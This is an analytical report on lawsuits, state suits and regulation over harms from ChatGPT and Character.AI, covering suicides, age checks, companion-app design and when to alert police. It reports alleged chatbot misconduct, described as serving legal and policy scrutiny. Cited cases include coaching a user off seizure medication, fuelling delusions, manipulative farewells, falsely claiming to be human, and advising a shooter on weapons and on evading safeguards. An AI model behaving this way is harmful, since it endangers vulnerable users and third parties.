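So about 1.2 million people a week may have been bringing suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. This estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused those thoughts. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to count because they are rare. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of all users, that would add 400,000 people to the total. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not give a yearly total, because many of the same people probably return each week.

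OpenAI had just updated GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 mental-health professionals. It tested the update on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, using an automated grader to check the answers against OpenAI's rules. The updated model complied in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians also graded a smaller set of answers and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

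The rate of answers that broke the rules fell substantially, from 23% to 9%, but OpenAI wrote the rules, selected the conversations and built the grader. The clinicians are a useful check, although across the mental-health tests they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Some disagreement is understandable, since experienced therapists may differ over whether a reply is warm enough or too quick to mention a hotline.

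OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations in which its models were likely to fail, and most real conversations are easier. Multiplying the 9% failure rate by 1.2 million people, which gives 108,000 a week, therefore overstates how many suicidal people ChatGPT fails. Suppose that 2% of real conversations are as hard as those in the test, and that the model fails in 9% of these and 0.1% of the rest. If each of the 1.2 million people has one conversation a week, the model fails in about 3,300 conversations a week. If 20% of real conversations are that hard, the total is about 22,600.

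The true number could be outside this range, since people may have many conversations a week and OpenAI has not published the share of hard ones. An answer that explains a suicide method is also far more dangerous than one that omits a hotline, though both break the rules. To estimate the harm, OpenAI would need to have clinicians review a random sample of real conversations about suicide, with strong protection for users' privacy, and publish how many answers failed and how badly.

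Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, independently tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an "unacceptable risk" on 7 October 2026. Oregon cites the results in a lawsuit. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the lawsuit as stating that, across more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no resource of any kind 25% of the time.

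This result is easier to verify than OpenAI's compliance scores, because anyone can see whether an answer mentions a hotline, a professional or medical help. With about 200 prompts, chance could move the figure by around six percentage points either way. Neither this figure nor OpenAI's 9% can be multiplied by the number of teenage users to estimate how many are affected, because the testers and OpenAI both chose their prompts. Still, the crisis referral is OpenAI's simplest safeguard, and a product built for teenagers should not omit it in a quarter of the cases that call for it.

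### The California cases

Other families had sued OpenAI by the end of 2025. In November their lawyers asked for a single judge to handle eight cases, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the request. Five of the eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In four of them the families argued that OpenAI had violated California's criminal law against aiding or encouraging suicide. They used this to claim negligence per se, which treats the violation of a safety law as proof of carelessness.

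A judge in San Francisco granted the request on 30 January 2026, over the objection of one plaintiff's lawyer. The order brought in cases from San Diego, Alameda and Los Angeles (San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, whereas The Volokh Conspiracy and National Law Review count 12. Coordination lets one judge manage the evidence and legal questions the cases share, such as what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o before its launch, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss.

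The cases differ a great deal on that point. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits that it expects to be added to the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. His lawyers say he had no history of mental-health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If they can prove this, OpenAI will not be able to point to earlier risk factors as it did in the Raine case. The plaintiffs in the other two suits, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say ChatGPT led them into psychosis, from which they are now recovering.

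The coordinated cases have produced no finding that OpenAI is liable. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### The Soelberg case

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Fortune (2025) reported that Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in a California state court on 11 December, claiming that ChatGPT had intensified her son's paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Later that month, the administrator of Soelberg's estate sued OpenAI in federal court.

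OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because it largely overlapped with the first. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths*, 2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI was to blame for either death.

His reasons still matter for later cases. Seeborg wrote, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, that a design that encourages violence towards others is not necessarily the same as one that encourages self-harm. OpenAI might also have known about one danger and not the other, which would affect the claims about warnings. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard against suicide covers every harm that may follow from a user's delusions. For example, a self-harm classifier might not flag a message about a mother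 who is supposedly spying on her son.

Adams also had no opportunity to protect herself. Parental controls, break reminders and user warnings would not have helped her, because she was not the one using ChatGPT. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

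### When the danger is medical advice

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, had epilepsy and died in February 2026. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. According to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for reducing her medicine and discouraged her from discussing the change with her doctors.

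IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* describes the alleged sequence in more detail. Wan feared the medicine was affecting her speech and concentration in job interviews. ChatGPT at first recommended medical supervision, but later planned how to reduce her dose to zero over about 25 days. When she described confusion and lost time, it said her brain was adjusting. After she reported a seizure, it encouraged her to continue.

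The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and tests found little of the medicine in her body. This is consistent with the parents' account, since stopping such a medicine abruptly can increase the risk of seizures. But such deaths also occur among people who take their medicine as prescribed, so stopping may not have caused hers. The parents would have to show that ChatGPT's advice was a substantial factor in her decision to stop and that stopping contributed to her death. They have an advantage over many other plaintiffs because they allege that the advice led to a specific act with a known medical risk.

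OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. It also said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. The company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after Wan's estimated date of death.

The suicide safeguards probably would not have helped her. She was not asking how to harm herself, so a self-harm classifier would have had little to detect, and the conversation may have looked like ordinary support for a patient. A suitable safeguard would recognise that she was reducing a medicine that is dangerous to stop, refuse to write a schedule without a doctor's involvement, and urge her to seek help at once if she reported new symptoms. It would have to keep doing this for several weeks, even if she objected. Developers can test for this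 by having clinicians write long conversations in which the patient wants the wrong answer.

Over-refusal is a danger here too. Many people ask chatbots about side effects because they can't see a doctor quickly, and a model that refused to discuss prescriptions would leave them worse informed. A model can explain the risks of stopping a medicine without helping someone stop it. Another suit alleges a similar problem with illegal drugs. Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use* (2026) reports on a claim from May that GPT-4o acted as a "drug coach" for a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose. The family says the model failed to warn him about lethal combinations.

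### The states' suits over safety claims

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate but coordinated suits. Oregon sued on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* also mentions a recent suit by California.

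*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies unfounded claims of safety as the main charge in the October suits. Consumer-protection laws forbid businesses to mislead their customers. If a company advertises a ladder as safe for 150 kilograms knowing that it bends at 100, a state can generally act before anyone falls. Similarly, the states argue that OpenAI broke the law when it told parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers and had been adequately tested.

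This theory avoids some of the difficulties of the Raine case. A state that accuses a company of deception usually has to show that the company's statements would mislead ordinary consumers, but not why a particular person died. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state had led him to sue, according to KLCC. However, the rules vary between states, and several of the suits go beyond deception. Oregon also claims negligence and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with public health or safety), and it will need evidence of actual harm for both. Freedom Bunker reports that the state based its $2.035 billion claim on how many children in Oregon use ChatGPT or have access to it. That is a weak basis for damages, since most of those children have presumably not been harmed.

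The states cite a wide range of statements. Bernard and Hendrix mention the 12+ or 13+ age rating OpenAI gave its app, and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Courts tend to dismiss general praise of a product as sales talk, so a remark that safety is a "top priority" probably won't help the states much. A specific claim about testing, age checks or alerts to parents is easier to prove false.

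Consumer law can therefore give a voluntary safety commitment some force, even when there is no procedure for enforcing it. It may also encourage companies to promise less, since a lawyer who reads these complaints might well advise a developer to publish fewer test results and avoid precise descriptions of its safeguards. But withholding information is also risky. According to Oregon Business Report's *AG takes action against Open AI* (2026), Oregon also accuses OpenAI of selling a product with serious safety problems that it did not disclose. A company is probably safest if it publishes specific results together with their limits, such as a lower score in long conversations.

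OpenAI's fullest reply is in Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. The company says users must be at least 13, those under 18 need a parent's permission, and the teenage version reduces exposure to self-harm, violence and sexual content. It also says that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that they spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. OpenAI also wants any new rules to apply to the whole industry.

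The usage figures are a fair answer to the suggestion that ChatGPT harms teenagers in general, but a weak one to the cases in which people died, because an average doesn't show how much the heaviest users use it. If Adam Raine did spend 3.7 hours a day with ChatGPT, he used it about 15 times as much as the average teenager in OpenAI's statement.

Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) makes a better point in OpenAI's favour, that all the incidents in the October suits may date from before the release of ChatGPT for Teens. Improvements made in August 2026 can't make an earlier statement true, so they would not protect OpenAI from penalties for past deception, but they could weaken the case for a court order to change the product. The states reply that it is far from clear whether the new version is any less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's results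 support their doubts.

*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states are asking for orders that would change how ChatGPT works, as well as civil penalties and damages. They may get some of these changes through a settlement, without a verdict. In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to young people on Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial and required stronger protections for children.

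## Character.AI: companion chatbots and minors

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a lover or a fictional character, and people use it mainly for company. OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as an assistant, but some users began to confide in it. Character Technologies, the start-up behind the app Character.AI, offered relationships with invented characters from the start.

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. They left in November 2021 and opened their app to the public about a year later. The model behind it almost certainly posed little catastrophic risk. Anthropic placed the leading models of 2023 below its threshold for such risk, and there is no reason to think a model built for conversation was an exception.

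### How a companion keeps its users

To make a character on Character.AI, a user enters a name, a description and a longer definition of how it should behave. Users can also invent a persona for themselves, such as a prince in the character's kingdom. They therefore help define the relationship, and can adjust it until the character is the friend or partner they want.

Memory makes the relationship harder to leave. A character that recalls last week's quarrel with a parent seems to know the user, who would have to tell a new character everything again. Garcia (2025), whose son died after months on the app, told a Senate committee that this memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids".

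Some apps also try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot responded with a tactic such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that it had something left to tell them.

A companion chatbot does not need a very capable model. Users notice when a programming assistant's code does not run, but a question like "How was your day?" has no wrong answer, and a user who enjoys a story will overlook a clumsy line. The pauses, stammers and typing dots that make a character seem human are easy to produce. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that Character.AI handled 20,000 queries a second, a fifth of Google Search's volume, and that people spent about four times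 as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Judge Anne Conway set out the allegations in her *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She had to assume at that stage that the alleged facts were true, and they have not been tested at trial.

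Garcia alleged that her son became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. The conversations were often romantic and sometimes sexual, and he wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. He withdrew to his bedroom, gave up basketball and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the app and blamed social media. Five days before his death, his parents confiscated his phone. He found it, and in his last messages he promised the character that he would come home to her, and the chatbot asked him to do so. As in the Raine case, the last messages showed little sign of danger unless read with the months of conversation before them.

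Garcia also complained that the app itself did not verify users' ages, gave them no way to report problems and did not let them exclude indecent content. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024. Some characters presented themselves as therapists, and many insisted they were real people when asked.

### Is the app a product?

Like the Raines' claims, Garcia's claims of design defect and failure to warn depended partly on whether the software was a product. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and rejected claims that a video game was defective because it inspired someone to kill.

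Conway allowed the product claims to proceed so far as they arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas or expressions within it. She drew on an earlier Florida case in which a court treated the Lyft app as a product because it had allegedly distracted a driver. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged faults in the app's design.

A post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical". Goldman argues that an app's design is part of its developer's expression, and that nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app communicates.

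His objection is stronger for some features than for others. A court doesn't need to read any conversations to decide whether an app checks ages or has a button for reporting problems. The human mannerisms are harder to separate from the content. A character shows nervousness by writing "Uhm", for example, so an order to remove the mannerisms would change what the character says.

The judge let most of the case continue, including claims of negligence and deceptive trade practices and the claims against Google. Garcia had alleged that Google's staff knew of the dangers of LaMDA, and that Character.AI could not have run without Google's specialised computing services. Google has said it played no part in developing Character.AI's products. Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at the son, not his mother.

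### Is the output protected speech?

The defendants' broadest argument rested on the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to punish or limit speech. A damages award counts as government action because a court imposes it. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* sets out Character.AI's position that courts had consistently dismissed negligence and product claims over harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also relied on its users' right to receive speech, an argument that would not require the chatbot to have its own rights.

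Conway agreed that the company could defend its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot characters to those in video games, which the Supreme Court treats as protected speech, without explaining what the two had in common. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that it was not clear that a person had made an expressive choice when a language model produced a sentence. She relied on a concurring opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a platform that leaves moderation to an AI tool is still expressing a view.

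Goldman holds that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is who is speaking. He also considers a concurring opinion weak support because it is not law. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the free-speech organisation FIRE urged the court to let the companies appeal immediately, warning that the question had profound implications for a tool people use to find information and create knowledge.

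There is a good practical argument for protecting chatbot output as speech. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites the case of two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia that wrongly described a species as safe. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court feared that such liability would deter people from writing about anything that might lead to injury. A developer facing the same threat might stop its chatbot from answering questions about cleaning chemicals or toothache. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports another concern that, without protection, a government could dictate which political views a chatbot may express.

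The mushroom case is a poor match for Garcia's, though, because a companion chatbot responds to one person, stores what he has confided and can prompt him to come back. An encyclopedia's publisher gives every reader the same page without knowing who is reading. FIRE accepts that an AI system's role as a companion or agent may raise different First Amendment questions from its role as a source of information. A court could protect the output as speech and still require age checks, if it found the requirement narrow enough.

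Goldman's claim that the government can never require age checks online has become harder to defend. In June 2025, a month after his post, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. A companion app carries much more speech that minors are entitled to see, so the ruling does not settle whether the government can require age checks for Character.AI.

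### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person libelled in a Facebook comment can usually sue the commenter but not Facebook. Conway does not list Section 230 among the defences in Garcia's case.

Section 230 would have been an awkward defence for Character.AI. It does not protect material that a company helped to create, and Character.AI's model wrote the characters' replies. The company could have answered that users supply the descriptions and steer the stories, but Garcia alleged that even custom characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data. To rely on Section 230, the company would also have had to say that the words came from someone else, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that they are its own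 protected expression.

The defence has since become less useful in some courts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled in a social media case that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon strongly criticise the decision in *Section 230*, a collection of Techdirt posts, arguing that the law's main value was that it ended bad cases early, before a small company had spent heavily on lawyers. The ruling does not bind Florida's courts and did not concern a chatbot.

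### The settlement, and the next test

On 7 January 2026 a court filing showed that Garcia had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026) reports that the defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Legal Newsline's *Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit* quotes the families' lawyers praising Character.AI's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenage safety.

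The settlement left the main legal questions open. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* lists three: whether chatbots are products, whether they cause the harm when many things contribute to a suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects their output. Conway had decided only that Garcia's claims were plausible enough to continue, and other judges may follow or ignore her order.

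The next ruling may also come from Florida, where victims of a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University and their families have sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). One widow has replied that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The plaintiffs amended several of the suits, and *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss those too. The court would probably apply the same Florida product law that Conway applied, but to different facts, since the alleged harm came from information given to an attacker rather than from a relationship with a child.

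### Closing open-ended chat to minors

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with characters for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it limited their conversations to two hours a day. Teenagers could still use characters in more structured features, such as making stories and videos. HWSW's Hungarian report *Megállapodott a Character.AI a pereskedő családokkal* notes that the company introduced a new age-estimation tool at the same time.

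This is a much stronger safeguard than a crisis referral or a break reminder, because it removes the activity itself and does not depend on a classifier recognising distress in a love story. It also takes something away from teenagers who used the app harmlessly to write fiction or practise a difficult conversation. An abrupt end may distress the most attached users, as the loss of GPT-4o did some adults.

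There is little public evidence on the bar's effect. The company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, but it could count only those it had identified. To judge the bar, outsiders would need to know how many teenagers stayed on by passing as adults, how many moved to less careful apps, and whether those who stopped felt better. Kentucky's lawsuit doesn't answer these questions either. The state filed the full version in October 2026. According to NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly"*, it alleges that characters encouraged self-harm and extreme dieting, but the examples date from 2025, one of them from March, and the circumstances of the chats are unclear.

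By then Character Technologies was in bankruptcy. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings asking for protections in any sale of the business. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports their objection that the limits on minors are voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them. The company's records of private conversations, including children's, could also pass to the buyer. A formal commitment would help only if it also bound the new owner.

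### How to tell who is a minor

A ban on minors works only as well as the company's age assurance. Four methods are common, and the more accurate ones generally require users to give up more privacy.

The simplest age check is self-declaration, in which the user enters a date of birth. It reveals almost no personal information but keeps almost nobody out. A 2022 survey for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that 32% of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over.

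The second method predicts age from behaviour. OpenAI began introducing it in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active and how their use changes over time. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT gives the user the under-18 version. Adults wrongly given this version can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document through an outside company.

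The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one stage misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. For every million teenage users, that would leave 120,000 without the stronger protections. A lower cut-off would catch more minors but would send more adults to the selfie check. Behavioural prediction spares most users from handing over a document, but it requires the company to analyse everyone's habits, including those of adults who do not want this.

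The third method, face estimation, uses a model to guess a person's age from a photograph, without necessarily establishing who they are. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2024 that the best average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years, from 4.3 a decade earlier. If the errors followed a bell curve, a system with a 3.1-year average error and a cutoff of 18 would mistake about 30% of 16-year-olds for adults and about 30% of 20-year-olds for minors.

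A company can let in fewer minors by asking for other proof of age from anyone who appears to be under 25. On the same assumption, it would let in about 1% of 16-year-olds without that proof but ask nearly four in five 22-year-olds for it. Real systems may do better or worse, since accuracy varies with image quality and between groups of people. Users also give up some privacy by submitting a facial image, which the company or its supplier may promise to delete.

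Identity documents are the most reliable evidence of age, though a child can borrow a parent's card and some adults have none. They are also the most harmful if leaked. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a supplier's systems and might have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of them submitted to dispute a decision about the user's age. A leak from a companion app could link users' real names to years of intimate conversation.

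For an app like Character.AI, the most sensible arrangement is probably to predict age from behaviour first, offer face estimation to users flagged as possible minors, and ask for documents only as a last resort. Only a minority of users would then have to provide the most sensitive data, but a teenager who writes like an adult may never be asked to prove their age.

### Trials on loneliness and dependence

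Lawsuits describe the worst outcomes but cannot show how common those outcomes are. Fang and her colleagues at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial in which 981 adults had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, each of which paired one form of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

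At the end they compared the groups on four measures, adjusting for people's starting scores and the time they spent using the chatbot. Emotional dependence included distress at being separated from the chatbot, and problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use. The table gives the main regression coefficients. Those in the first three rows can be read roughly as differences in points on each scale.

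| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Socialising with people (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice against text | −0.04 | Not given | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice against text | −0.03 | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal against open-ended talk | +0.03 | Not given | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Longer daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

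The effects of design were small, and some were unexpected. People who used the engaging voice were less dependent than those who used plain text, and people who had personal conversations were less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. The advantages of voice faded with longer use. Heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text so, as with flattery, a colder tone is not a reliable safeguard.

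The last row of the table, which has attracted the most attention, shows a correlation. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot but not the amount of use. People who talked longer ended up lonelier and more dependent. The chatbot may have caused this, or people whose month was going badly may have turned to it more. Adjusting for loneliness at the start only partly rules out the second explanation.

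The trial also cannot show whether using a chatbot is better than not using one, because every participant used one. Average loneliness and socialising fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

The trial also provides little evidence about boys like Sewell Setzer. The participants were adults with an average age of about 40, and 71.5% had never used a companion chatbot. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. Those who had used companion apps before showed more dependence at the end, although this too is a correlation. A trial that assigned lonely teenagers to hours of romantic role-play would be unethical, so better evidence will probably have to come from companies' own records and from studies that follow young users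 over several years.

Other research finds benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues report experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the relief recurred over a week of use. Much of the relief seemed to come from users feeling heard.

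These findings are compatible with those from MIT. Talking to a chatbot can make someone feel better that evening, but doing so every evening for a year leaves less time for friends. A one-week study is too short to detect this longer-term effect, and a four-week study may be too. The benefits are still a reason not to ban companion chatbots for adults, particularly those who are housebound or recently bereaved. The benefits carry less weight for 14-year-olds, who are still learning how to make friends and were not included in these studies.

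### California's SB 243 and other measures

California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), in force since 1 January 2026, was among the first laws written for companion chatbots. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and excludes customer-service bots and most characters in video games. It has four main parts:

- An operator must disclose that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled.
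- It must have a protocol to stop the chatbot producing content about suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish the details. From July 2027 it must report the number of referrals to the state each year.
- For users it knows to be minors, it must say that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.
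- Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The right to sue is the most important of these. A family suing under SB 243 has to prove that the operator broke a specific rule and that the violation caused an injury, but not that the app is a product. Causation may be as hard to prove as it was for Garcia, but it is easy to check whether an app had a published protocol or sent a reminder.

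The break reminders are no stronger than ChatGPT's, and a teenager who talks for two hours every night would never see one. The word "knows" leaves a bigger gap, because an operator that avoids finding out its users' ages has fewer duties than one that checks. The count of referrals will be useful but as hard to interpret as Anthropic's counts of banned accounts.

Washington State's House Bill 2225, enacted in 2026, more directly addresses how companion chatbots keep users engaged. For minors, it restricts techniques such as prompting the child to return for emotional support or having the chatbot act lonely when the child wants to leave. These restrictions come closer to addressing the conduct that Garcia described. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the GUARD Act, in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users'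 ages. This would close the gap left by the "knows" standard, but every adult would also have to prove their age.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, began an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children, enforce age limits and use what people tell their chatbots. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The public record lacks information on, for example, how long minors talk to companions and what happened after a company restricted minors' use of them. The answers could fill many of these gaps, but only if the FTC publishes them in enough detail.

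## Tumbler Ridge: when a company should report a user to the police

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

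At the time of the ban, OpenAI had not yet rated any of its models High in the areas it tracks for catastrophic risk. Eight deaths are also far fewer than the 50 in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The dispute is mainly about escalation, or passing a flagged conversation to human reviewers and sometimes to the police or another outside body.

### What OpenAI knew in June 2025

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described the company's decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral.

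About a dozen employees debated at the time whether to act, according to The Standard, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the province alleges the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, but company leaders refused because the case did not meet a "higher threshold". It is unclear how many people wanted to call the police. The mother of a wounded girl has said twelve, while Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs refer to two reviewers.

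OpenAI has also described its threshold in different ways. 1News (2026) reports it as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, whereas The Standard quotes the company as referring to a "credible or imminent plan". OpenAI seems to have announced the first test but applied the second. The difference could have decided the case, because someone who describes shootings for several days may be a serious risk without having chosen a place or a date.

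Requiring a threat to be "imminent" also tends to exclude early warnings, which give police and doctors the most time to act. The attack came eight months after the review, so even a reviewer who foresaw it would have had trouble calling it imminent.

Infobae reports OpenAI's argument that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, which supports the claim that the company could not have known the target. OpenAI also says that use fell from an average of about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three from November, but this helps the company less because the drop came five months after the ban. US prosecutors allege that Van Rootselaar discussed the attack with an accomplice on Discord from November, so some of the most revealing messages were probably on another company's service.

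### From a flag to a phone call

A company that monitors conversations for violence has to make a choice at each of five steps:

1. Software flags an account. The company decides how high a score must be, and whether to score each message alone or the account's whole history. Most flags for rare crimes are false, so a flag justifies only a closer look.
2. People read the conversations. The company decides how much they may read and whether they include anyone trained to assess threats. They can see what a user wrote, but not whether there is a gun in the house.
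3. The company acts on the account. It can issue a warning, limit some features or ban the user.
4. Someone decides whether to tell an outsider. The company needs a threshold, and has to choose whether reviewers can apply it themselves or must ask their managers.
5. The company chooses what to send and to whom. A name, an email address and a rough location may be enough for the police to find the user. Sending the whole history would give them more context but would expose far more of the user's private life.

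In this case, OpenAI stopped after the third step. A ban can stop a scammer who depends on the product, but it does little to protect people from a user who may attack them with a gun. A ban also makes the user harder to monitor. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had released her name.

The chatbot's own answers may also have been dangerous. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026) summarises reports in Mother Jones magazine that ChatGPT advised the shooter on improving an ammunition device and on avoiding its own safeguards. If this is accurate, refusal training also failed, and better escalation would only have been a second line of defence.

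OpenAI could also have tried to contact someone other than the police, such as a parent or a local crisis team. Van Rootselaar was 17 when the company banned her account, and according to the judge in the California lawsuits, she had told ChatGPT she was a minor with mental-health problems. But ChatGPT had no alerts to parents until that September, and a parent may be one of the people in danger, as her mother was.

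### What the companies say they will report

In its August 2025 post on mental-health safeguards, OpenAI said it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. But the two kinds of cases overlap, because some people who plan to kill others also intend to die.

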